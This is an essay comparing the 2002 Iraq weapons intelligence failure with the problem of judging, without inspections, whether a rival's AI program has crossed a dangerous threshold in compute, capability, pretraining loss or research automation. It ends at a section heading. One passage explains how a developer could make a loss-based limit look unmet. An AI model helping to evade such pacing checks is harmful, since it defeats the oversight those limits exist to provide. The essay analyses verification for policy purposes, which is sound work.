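# The 2003 Iraq weapons intelligence failure and national judgments that a rival's AI program has become dangerous

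## The Iraq estimate, what was found, and the comparison with AI

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most also judged that it was rebuilding a nuclear weapons program. A US-led coalition invaded in March 2003. The team that searched the country afterwards found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear program. This is one of the best-documented intelligence failures, because governments released much of the underlying material and official inquiries in two countries examined it over more than a decade.

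The United States may one day need to make a similar judgment about artificial intelligence. Strategists in Washington are discussing what to do if China comes close to building AI that could shift the balance of power, and the options go as far as bombing Chinese data centers. Analysts would first have to conclude that the Chinese program had become dangerous. Much like the analysts who wrote about Iraq, they would have only fragments of evidence about a rival with good reasons to hide its work, and they would be working for a government that might already favor one answer.

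### From the Gulf War to the search for weapons

Iraq's weapons programs had once been real. Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s, and by the 1991 Gulf War it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents and was working toward a nuclear weapon. After a coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire and sent in inspectors. A special commission, UNSCOM, inspected chemical, biological and missile work, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected nuclear work. Trade sanctions were to remain in place until Iraq disarmed.

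Iraq destroyed much of its weapons material, hid a good deal of it, and lied about both. Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programs, defected in 1995, and the documents Iraq then handed over proved that it had been deceiving the inspectors. UNSCOM withdrew on December 16, 1998, after harassment and Iraqi refusal to cooperate, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that has published many of the main documents. American and British aircraft bombed suspected weapons sites over the next few days. For almost four years afterward, UN inspectors had little access beyond a yearly IAEA visit to Iraq's stored uranium.

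Charles Duelfer, who later led the search for weapons, told senators that the sanctions on Iraq had been in "free fall" until the attacks of September 11, 2001 changed the international mood, as Kerr reports in *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*. The attacks also made the U.S. government much less willing to tolerate an uncertain danger. President George W. Bush's administration had already made clear that it would not accept the status quo in Iraq, and during 2002 it began to threaten war openly.

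The agencies had still not written a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. An Estimate is a joint written judgment of the US intelligence agencies, and many readers read only its opening summary, the key judgments. Congress requested one while it was debating whether to authorize force. Senator Richard Durbin wrote to the Director of Central Intelligence, George Tenet, on September 9, 2002, and three other senators sent letters over the next eight days. The officer in charge finished the work in about three weeks. A Department of Energy analyst put the normal time at four to six months, according to the Senate intelligence committee's account in *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate* (2004). To save time, the drafters copied much of the text from papers the agencies had already agreed on.

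The committee concluded that the short deadline caused none of the fundamental analytical flaws. Several analysts told the committee that more time would have improved the wording, and some pointed to sentences they wished they had qualified, but many of them also said that their main conclusions would have been the same. If the committee was right, the same people working more slowly with the same evidence and assumptions would have produced a better-worded estimate that was still wrong.

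Congress voted to authorize force in the second week of October. In November the Security Council demanded that Iraq accept tougher inspections, and inspectors returned on November 27, with the IAEA again handling nuclear work and a new body, UNMOVIC, handling the rest. Iraq submitted a 12,000-page declaration on December 7 claiming that it had no current programs, and senior American officials quickly rejected it. By February 2003 the inspectors had reported no stockpiles and no revived nuclear program, though they still had many unanswered questions. The United States and Britain sought a second resolution to authorize war, gave up when it became clear that the Council would not pass one, and invaded on March 19.

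A military task force made the first search. In May 2003 the administration replaced it with the Iraq Survey Group, about 1,500 people under a US general. The Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence had jointly commissioned the group, as Duelfer recounts in *Finding the Truth*. David Kay, a former UN inspector, led the search at first. He told Congress in January 2004 that Iraq had already destroyed its weapons. Duelfer then took over and published the full report on September 30, 2004.

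### What the agencies judged and what the search found

The middle column below is based on the key judgments of the 2002 Estimate, formally titled *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*. The right-hand column is based on the Iraq Survey Group's 2004 findings, published under headings such as *Regime Strategic Intent*, and on Duelfer's testimony as Kerr reported it.

| Program | What the agencies judged in October 2002 | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
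|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Iraq has chemical weapons and is again making mustard, sarin, cyclosarin and VX. It probably holds at least 100 metric tons of agent and possibly as much as 500, much of it added in the last year. | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991. There were no credible signs of later production. Searchers found a small number of old, abandoned munitions. |
| Biological | Research, production and weaponization are all active, and most parts are larger and more advanced than before the Gulf War. Iraq has mobile production plants. The chances are even that the program includes smallpox. | Iraq appears to have destroyed its weapons in 1991 and 1992, and it gave up the program in the mid-1990s. There was no evidence of mobile plants or of smallpox stocks. |
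| Nuclear | Iraq has no weapon yet and too little material to make one. Most agencies believe that it restarted its program around December 1998. It will probably have a weapon within the decade, by 2007 to 2009. | Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, ended the program in 1991. There was no evidence of a concerted effort to restart it, and Iraq's ability to do so had decayed. |
| Missiles and drones | Iraq has missiles that can fly beyond the UN limit of 150 km. It may be hiding up to a few dozen Scud-type missiles. It probably intends a new drone to deliver biological agents. | Iraq had built one type of prohibited missile and had plans for others with ranges of 400 to 1,000 km, none of which reached production. It had kept no Scuds after 1991. The drones were not for delivering such weapons. |

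The State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, dissented from the nuclear judgment. Two pieces of evidence behind the table's claims later became notorious. The claim about mobile plants came largely from a single defector, code-named Curveball, and the nuclear case relied on Iraq's purchases of aluminum tubes.

The agencies got some things right, including that Iraq had missiles that exceeded the permitted range. The UN allowed Iraq to build missiles with a range of up to 150 km, so nobody had to establish whether a missile program existed. The agencies only had to judge whether the missiles flew farther than that, and Iraq had to test them in the open air. Observers have nothing comparable to help them assess a nerve-agent stockpile. One success is weak evidence for a general rule, but it suggests that thresholds are easier to judge when they are numerical and when crossing them leaves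 a visible trace.

They were also right that Iraq had no nuclear weapon and that its illegal oil income was growing fast, and they had a fair idea of Saddam's ambitions. The Survey Group concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild the programs once sanctions had gone, mainly because he was worried about Iran. It found no written plan or planning staff, but Saddam's lieutenants understood the goal from long acquaintance with him and from his occasional remarks. His first priority was ending the sanctions, and he saw that the discovery of a weapons program would wreck any chance of that. Kerr notes that for some kinds of weapon Iraq had intentions without capabilities, while for others it had leftover capabilities but showed no sign of intending to use them. Iraq could probably have made large quantities of mustard agent within three to six months of deciding to, but there is no sign that it had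 made that decision.

The search had limits. Looters had stripped many sites, an insurgency made travel dangerous, and the officials in American custody feared prosecution. Iraq's conventional ammunition dumps were too large to check in full. The group never got a clear account of how Iraq had disposed of its bulk biological agent, and it never resolved whether Iraq had organized its chemical industry with weapons in mind.

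Still, its main finding is hard to doubt. The officials who commissioned the group belonged to the administration that had made the case for war, and they had good reason to hope it would find something. The group had captured documents and could question Saddam and many of the regime's senior figures. It also re-examined each of the old warning signs. Before the war, analysts had watched activity at ammunition depots and read it as the movement of chemical weapons. The group investigated 11 major depots and found other plausible explanations for what the analysts had seen. At Musayyib, the storage site thought to have the strongest link to chemical weapons, there had been no such activity.

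Iraq was hiding some things. Its intelligence service ran undeclared laboratories that tested poisons, including on human subjects. An official had kept some biological seed stocks until 2003. Iraq also failed to declare several missile research projects. The suspicion that Iraq was cheating was therefore correct, but the conclusion that it had hundreds of tons of nerve and mustard agent was badly wrong.

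### The inquiries and their limits

Four inquiries provided most of the explanation for how this happened. They could not all examine the same questions, which affects how much readers can rely on their findings.

The Senate intelligence committee's July 2004 report examined how the agencies had collected and analyzed their intelligence. The committee left the question of whether officials' public statements had matched that intelligence to a second phase, which it did not finish until 2008. In Britain, a committee under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, also reported in July 2004. The British government had asked it to compare the intelligence Britain gathered and used before the war with what the Survey Group had since found, and to recommend improvements. It focused on systems and procedures and largely avoided individual blame and the politics of the decision to go to war.

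President Bush appointed the third inquiry in February 2004, a commission led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb. It reported in March 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons. It also covered Libya, al-Qaeda, Iran and North Korea, among others. The Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence* points out that the commission did not examine how policymakers had used the intelligence. The commission found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgments. That finding carries some weight, but the commission examined only the analysts' side of their exchange with officials.

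Britain's Chilcot inquiry had by far the widest brief. Gordon Brown's government set it up in 2009 under Sir John Chilcot, a retired civil servant, to examine British involvement in Iraq from 2001 to 2009, including the decision to go to war, ministers' use of intelligence, the fighting and the occupation. It reported in 2016, thirteen years after the invasion. Its report was the first full official account of how intelligence and policy interacted in the decision to go to war, but it covered only the decision made by Britain, the junior partner.

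### The same judgment about an AI program

An AI threshold is a stated level of training scale, capability or research automation beyond which an AI program counts as dangerous. Training scale is the easiest to quantify. Engineers measure it in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations computers perform to train one system. Capability means what the finished system can do. Research automation means how much of the work of building the next system is already done by current ones. Participants in the discussions behind the Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) thought definitions based on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI performance, were a poor guide to strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system could automate large parts of research and development, work alone over long periods, or affect military outcomes. Those questions are closer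 to what a government fears, but they are much harder to answer from outside.

A conditional halt is a commitment to stop some AI development once a stated threshold is reached. For example, the United States and China might each promise to stop training larger systems as soon as either country's AI could do most of the work of AI research. These promises would mean little unless each country could tell when the other had reached the threshold. A unilateral determination is one that a state makes for itself, without the agreement of any outside body. Such a determination can be wrong in two ways. In a false alarm, as happened with Iraq, the state judges that its rival has crossed the threshold when it has not. In a miss, the state fails to see that its rival has crossed it.

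A state may have to decide alone whether a rival's AI program has become dangerous, because no international body has the right to inspect a country's AI laboratories as UNMOVIC and the IAEA inspected Iraqi factories. The United States and China could each veto a Security Council resolution to create one, a power Iraq did not have. A government may also be unwilling to share its evidence for fear of revealing how it was collected. Or it may believe there is no time. If AI systems are speeding up the research that produces their successors, a year of negotiation over the evidence could look like a year's head start for the rival.

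A state that judged a rival's AI program to be dangerous could respond in several ways. If both had joined a conditional halt, it could declare the rival in breach and resume its own work. It could also impose sanctions or cut off supplies of advanced chips. More severe responses include sabotage and open attack.

Those last options have moved into mainstream policy writing. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, on August 27, 2026. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches human performance across a wide variety of tasks. Stokes does not forecast whether or when it will arrive. The report assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and examines what the United States and China might do while both pursue it, when one is about to achieve it, when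 only one has it, and when both do.

Two of the nine recommendations concern judging a rival. Stokes wants the government to develop "a technically sophisticated way to track inputs to AGI", along with key performance thresholds for the most advanced systems. Stokes also proposes that officials rehearse the circumstances that might lead the United States to block a Chinese AGI project and the means it could use. At an event the following week, Stokes went further, saying that agencies including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. This would improve on 2002, when the Estimate began as a late request from senators about to vote on a war, because an agency that has written down beforehand what would convince it has at least a standard to hold itself to. The risk is that planning an intervention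 makes officials want to find evidence that would support one.

*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a passage about a "laggard state" that tries to sabotage the leader's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. According to a French account, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, Stokes calls military strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war. The report also recommends diplomatic channels with China to discuss AGI, and it notes that the two countries' leaders agreed in May 2026 to set up a channel for talks on AI.

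An exercise of the kind Stokes proposes could be modeled on a series run by the RAND research institute and described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). Participants face a sudden AI-related crisis, and a simulated National Security Advisor leads them through what it means and how to respond. A designer with Iraq in mind would add a scenario in which the alarming intelligence is false and the players are not told.

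Two of the CNAS observations show why the underlying judgment would be difficult. Stokes warns that the arrival of AGI might not be a discrete or observable event. The agencies in 2002 at least knew what they were looking for, because a shell either contains sarin or does not. Stokes also describes China's approach as a messy mixture, in which AGI is becoming a higher priority for the government but does not guide the country's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's. Analysts might therefore have to judge a rival's intentions before the rival has settled them.

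The comparison with Iraq is imperfect. China is a nuclear-armed power with a huge economy, whereas Iraq was a mid-sized state under sanctions, so acting on a false alarm would do far more harm. In some respects the AI analyst has an easier job. Companies sell access to their models or publish them outright, so a foreign government can test many of them directly, which nobody could do with Iraq's supposed anthrax. But a mistake would probably be harder to discover. The world knows that the Iraq judgments were wrong because an army occupied the country and 1,500 people searched for the weapons. No such search would follow a mistaken finding about a Chinese AI program. The United States might sabotage a project, or abandon a halt, and never learn whether the threat had been real.

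### Updating the odds

To judge how much a piece of evidence should change their estimate of a claim, analysts can multiply the claim's prior odds by the evidence's likelihood ratio to get the new odds. The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 20% probability means odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a rival buys an unusual quantity of chips, and this purchase is three times as probable if the rival has crossed a threshold as if it has not. An analyst who began at 20% moves to odds of 3 to 4, or about 43%. A colleague who began at 80% moves from odds of 4 to 1 to odds of 12 to 1, or about 92%. If the purchase is equally probable either way, the ratio is 1 and neither analyst should change their estimate.

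## Defining the threshold before looking for evidence

To use a likelihood ratio, an analyst needs a definite claim. The analyst must know what would make the claim true in order to estimate how probable a chip purchase would be if it were true. In 2002 the claim that Iraq had "weapons of mass destruction" programs covered at least four separate claims: that Iraq had nerve agent or anthrax in storage (stocks), that Iraqi plants were making more (production), that Iraq had the equipment, materials and people to start making weapons if it chose to (capacity), and that Saddam wanted such weapons (intent).

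In the key judgments of *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the agencies mixed these claims, sometimes within one sentence. They wrote that Iraq had some biological agents and was capable of quickly producing and weaponizing a variety of them. The first part of that sentence is about stocks and the second is about capacity, and either could be true without the other. Iraq turned out, for example, to have the capacity to produce mustard agent but no stockpile of it.

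The evidence for the four claims was uneven. On chemical capacity, the agencies cited a range of secret reports that Iraq had bought enough chemicals and equipment for limited production inside its civilian industry. On chemical stocks, they admitted to having "little specific information" but gave a figure for the stockpile in the same sentence. A senator who had listed the evidence for each claim separately would have found very little for the claim about stocks.

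The judgment about intent was the best supported. Even INR, the main dissenter, believed that Saddam still wanted nuclear weapons, and the search later confirmed the general picture of his ambitions. But a belief about intent can make weak evidence about stocks look stronger than it is. For example, the agencies wrote that gaps in Iraq's accounts to the UN inspectors suggested that it was hiding Scud-type missiles. The gaps could also have come from poor records, or from missiles that Iraq had destroyed without documenting it. Hidden missiles seem the natural explanation only to someone who already believes that Saddam wanted to keep them.

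Signs of intent should have counted for little as evidence that Iraq had weapons. Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that a ruler with hidden stocks is certain to show signs of wanting weapons, and a ruler without stocks has an 80% chance of showing the same signs, perhaps because he is waiting for sanctions to end. The likelihood ratio is 1.25, so an analyst who began by thinking hidden stocks were 50% likely should raise that to about 56%.

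### Two meanings of "reconstituting"

Most agencies also judged that Iraq was "reconstituting" its nuclear program. The key judgments don't define the word, so a reader has to infer its meaning from the evidence the agencies listed: Iraq's attempts to buy aluminum tubes, magnets, balancing machines and machine tools, its efforts to rebuild its staff of weapons specialists, and activity at several suspect sites. In this sense, a country is reconstituting a program once it begins to reassemble the parts.

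INR set a higher threshold. It accepted that Iraq was making at least a limited effort to maintain and acquire capabilities related to nuclear weapons, but it did not find a compelling case that Iraq was pursuing "an integrated and comprehensive approach to acquire nuclear weapons". INR said Iraq might be doing so, but thought the evidence inadequate. It also declined to predict when Iraq would finish work that INR did not see happening.

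The Department of Energy's position suggests that some of this disagreement was about what "reconstituting" meant. The department's experts thought the tubes were probably not for the nuclear program, and INR adopted their view. Yet the department agreed with the majority that reconstitution was under way, and INR did not. Since they agreed about the tubes, they either weighed the rest of the evidence differently or meant different things by "reconstituting", and nobody could tell which from the key judgments.

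The difference mattered to a Congress debating war, because a limited effort to keep skills and equipment together might call for export controls and inspectors, while a coherent drive toward a bomb is much more alarming. INR's definition was also easier to test. The searchers found no concerted effort to restart the program, which settled the question as INR had defined it. Under the looser definition, officials could have kept arguing about what a particular machine tool was for.

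### What "dangerous" could mean for an AI program

The same four claims can be made about a rival's AI program. A stock corresponds to a finished model the rival already has. Production is a training run in progress, and capacity is the chips, methods and engineers needed for one. Intent is a plan to build such a system or to use it in a particular way. An official who says that China is close to dangerous AI might mean any of these.

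Unlike making more nerve agent, copying a finished AI model costs almost nothing, although running many copies takes a lot of chips. Going from no dangerous models to one therefore matters far more than going from one to five, whereas 500 tons of nerve agent is worse than 100.

An agency also has to choose what to measure. The main candidates are training compute, capability, pretraining loss and the share of AI research that AI itself does.

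### Training compute

A threshold in FLOP gives a foreign government something physical to look for, because large training runs need thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity. But only the developer knows how many FLOP a run actually used, and laboratories usually keep that number secret from competitors.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty based on thresholds for training compute. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress toward AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. The United States and China would lead a coalition that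 would use inspectors and other means to check compliance.

Nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and Scher and colleagues think that setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They therefore chose a limit that several existing models had already passed. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. They acknowledge that the same amount of training compute produces more capable models over time, so a model trained at their limit when a treaty took effect could be much stronger than one trained at that limit in 2025.

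In December 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The paper disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the paper, Kaplan thinks a developer that doesn't limit the speed of its own research might stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26. California and New York laws both use that figure to define a frontier model. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, but much of it goes into experiments, synthetic data and later training, and the size of one run no longer indicates what a model can do.

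An agency that judges a rival's AI program by scale alone can also raise a false alarm. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

### How a fixed limit ages

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that improvements in training methods cut the compute needed for a given result about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that needs 10^26 FLOP now would need about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The requirement would fall below 10^24, where the draft treaty's ban begins, after about 2.6 years, and below 10^22, where its monitoring begins, after a little over five.

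A limit that catches every dangerous system today will therefore miss equally dangerous ones later. Lowering it helps for a while. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company had been proposing since June 2026 to lower the regulatory threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOPs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of that decline. The parties to a halt could instead divide the limit by six every year, but they would have to agree on the rate, and the limit would eventually cover small, ordinary projects.

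The rate is uncertain. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the fall from 10^26 to 10^24 would take about 4.2 years. A successful halt might also slow the improvement, since researchers find better methods partly by running large experiments. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on training methods as well as training itself, because efficiency could still improve under a limit on scale alone.

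Uncertainty about efficiency also makes a rival's program harder to assess, even when analysts have measured its compute correctly. Suppose they establish that a Chinese laboratory used 5 × 10^25 FLOP in a run. If its methods are a year behind the best American ones, an American laboratory could get the same result with about 8 × 10^24 FLOP. If its methods are a year ahead, the American laboratory would need 3 × 10^26. These estimates differ by a factor of 36 because of uncertainty about the Chinese laboratory's methods, which satellites cannot photograph.

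The analysts would not know the compute exactly either. In a discussion of the Anthropic disclosure on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training runs, took the disclosure to mean that some of the Claude Opus 4 models had probably used less than 10^26. Nesov had earlier guessed about 3 × 10^26. Nesov then halved an estimate of the hardware involved, from the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to about 25,000. Nesov could use Anthropic's products and see its prices, while analysts studying a secret foreign project would have much less to work from.

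backslashN thought the disclosure was bad news for any international agreement that depends on tracking compute, because dangerous work might soon fit on hardware that nobody monitors. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. If Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods give a threefold saving, a rival would still need 10^26 to match it. Both could be right, at different dates. A compute limit may work for a few years and then fail, and the people relying on it will need some way of noticing when it has.

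### Measured capability

A threshold could be based on tests of what an AI system can do, since that is what governments fear. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch warns that a score means nothing on its own, although differences between models' scores are meaningful. When the index began, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task that models could complete, as measured by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. An intelligence agency that set its threshold at 190, for example, would still have to explain what a system with that score could do, and it could not be confident of the answer until such a system existed.

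A foreign government can test any model it can buy or download, but the strongest models may not be available either way. 机器之心 reports that on Anthropic's own version of the index, the company's best public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4, while a model it was using only internally in November 2026 scored 186.3. If the early relationship between points and task length still held, the internal model could handle tasks about 2.6 times as long. A Chinese analyst who tested every Claude model on sale would have missed this gap, and a secret government project might not sell any models.

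Testing is also becoming harder for people who do have access. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the capabilities most relevant to speeding up AI research were getting harder to measure. Test conditions also affect comparisons. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public configuration, so even its comparison with a domestic competitor was not quite equivalent.

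### Pretraining loss

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards it for solving problems and behaving well as an assistant. Pretraining loss measures only how well the model predicts tokens before reinforcement learning. The loss on each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the developer averages this over text the model has not seen. A lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2.

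In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) reported the company's internal measurements and argued that companies should use loss to compare models and inform shared safety standards. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage, which proposes that developers commit not to cross certain limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they have reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

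The case for using loss is that a single number tracks a broad range of abilities and keeps falling after benchmark scores reach their maximum. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and a fall in loss may be a sign of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but he does not know what they will be.

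That may be soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's figure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. An unreleased OpenAI model was at 0.732 in November. At the recent rate, OpenAI would reach 0.7 about two and a half months later and 0.68 about four months later.

Kaplan wrote the December paper as a reply to Pachocki. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most important for an outside analyst is that it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's own models illustrate this, using the figures that 机器之心 gives from the paper:

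| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the much more capable o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. An agency tracking only loss would have concluded that OpenAI was making no progress during the years when it developed models that reason at length before answering.

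Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make their loss look worse with almost no downside, for instance by changing how they adjust the learning rate near the end of training. Customers don't choose models by their loss, so nobody outside would notice. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme case: a very capable model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite perplexity. Auditors would catch that trick but might struggle with subtler ones. Kaplan thinks capability scores are harder to fake, because a company would have to sell a worse product or lie. That argument is much weaker for a secret state program, which has no customers.

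The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories toward heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers the riskier way to make models more capable. The threshold a foreign analyst relies on could therefore shift a rival's progress to the stage of training it does not cover.

Comparing laboratories is also awkward. Anthropic reported a loss of 0.237 for Fable 5.2, and OpenAI reported 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two models have similar capability scores. OpenAI measured its models on its own code, and Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. OpenAI employees answered that this is easy to adjust for, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could prepare a common test set. Larsen and colleagues support the proposal as a start, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They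 worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods during a halt without using them, so a company that then broke the agreement could catch up very quickly.

All of this assumes that the developer cooperates. To measure a rival's loss without its help, a government would need the raw model, which it would have to steal unless the rival had published it. Loss might therefore serve as one term of a conditional halt between states that let each other's auditors in, but it is of little use to a government judging a rival's program on its own.

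### The share of research done by AI

Many people think the most important threshold is the point at which AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, because progress could then speed up suddenly. Lorica (2026) argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the share of this work done by AI deserves at least as much attention as the usual measures of model performance. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes publishing that share, along with measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how companies divide up their computing power, because outsiders cannot currently see what happens inside AI laboratories.

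Even people with inside access have trouble interpreting the evidence. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with much more access than a foreign agency could hope for. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained quite uncertain about what it showed overall.

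Part of the difficulty is that a share of the work is different from a gain in speed. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the speed-up at 1.6 times for engineering but only 1.15 or 1.2 times for overall AI progress, because engineering is only part of the labor and experiments also need computing power. Simple arithmetic gives a similar answer if programming takes up 40% of a project, AI makes programming 1.6 times faster, and everything else goes at the old pace. The project then takes 0.6 + 0.4/1.6 = 0.85 of the original time, so it is about 1.18 times faster.

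At high shares, by contrast, a small difference in the share can mean a large difference in speed. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go ten times faster. At 99% it would go a hundred times faster. Real laboratories would run short of computing power well before that, but an outsider who could not tell 90% from 99% would have very little idea how fast the rival was moving. The kind of work matters as well. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still much worse at choosing goals. A laboratory could therefore truthfully report that AI did nearly all its experiments, even though people still made the decisions that set the pace.

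### Writing the question down

Westover and Sheffield (2026) faced a similar problem in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, which considers which uses of computing power should count as advancing AI. They wanted a definition that experts would apply consistently and that companies could not escape by relabeling their activities. Where the boundary was unclear, they preferred to count harmless work as dangerous rather than the reverse.

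That preference makes sense when a mistake means that a company loses some research computing. It would be a poor rule for a government considering sabotage or an air strike. An agency could therefore use a low threshold, perhaps set in FLOP, to decide when analysts should look harder, and a much stricter one to decide when to tell the president that a rival's program has become dangerous.

The stricter threshold should name one of the four claims and a date, because a judgment such as "China is pursuing dangerous AI" would be as vague as those of 2002. Analysts could instead ask whether, on a given day, a Chinese laboratory holds a trained model that can plan and carry out most of a leading laboratory's research without human direction. They may often have to answer that they do not know, as INR did about Iraq's nuclear program, but they could at least list in advance what they would expect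 to see if the answer were no.

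## Allowing for prior beliefs and for the rival's secrecy

In 2002 hardly anyone in the US intelligence agencies was looking for signs that Iraq had no weapons. The agencies assumed the weapons existed and told officers who ran human sources to find out how much Iraq was producing and where it hid its stocks. Analysts tended to treat informants who described active programs as valuable, and assumed that those who denied them were lying or ignorant. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes these practices and traces the habit back more than a decade.

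### Why analysts began almost certain

The agencies had badly underestimated Iraq once before. Inspectors who entered the country after the 1991 Gulf War found a nuclear weapons program larger and further advanced than the agencies had estimated. The 2002 Estimate recalled this error in its introduction and attributed it to thin information. Jervis (2010), in *Why Intelligence Fails*, describes the effect of such errors as overlearning, in which people take so much care not to repeat a painful mistake that they become more likely to make the opposite one. The September 11 attacks also pushed analysts toward overestimating threats, because critics blamed the agencies for failing to piece together the warnings.

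The second surprise was Hussein Kamel's defection in August 1995, which exposed Iraq's deception of the inspectors. Kamel also told his interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological material and that the programs were moribund, but the public heard that he had described continuing programs. Only the evidence of deception made a lasting impression. Jervis, a political scientist who studied the Iraq failure for the US government, could not discover who spread the false version or why analysts gave the real testimony so little weight.

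Analysts also expected Iraq to restart its programs once the inspectors left, and when UNSCOM withdrew in 1998 they began looking for signs of it. The Senate committee describes this expectation as "a hypothesis in search of evidence". The evidence was getting worse, because the agencies had relied heavily on the inspectors and now had satellite pictures of suspect buildings, scraps of information about purchases, and informants who no longer lived in Iraq. Analysts should have become less certain, but by 2002 their judgments had become more alarming.

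Analysts filled the gap in the evidence with old weapons that Iraq could not account for. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) suggests that they may have assumed that anything Iraq could not prove it had destroyed still existed and still worked. They may also have let their view of Saddam's character drive technical judgments, and failed to consider that chemical and biological agents lose strength over time.

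Iraq had built weapons of mass destruction, used some of them and lied about them for years, so an analyst in 1999 had good grounds for putting the chance of hidden weapons at 80%. The agencies' more serious mistakes were in how they treated later evidence.

### Group thinking and layering

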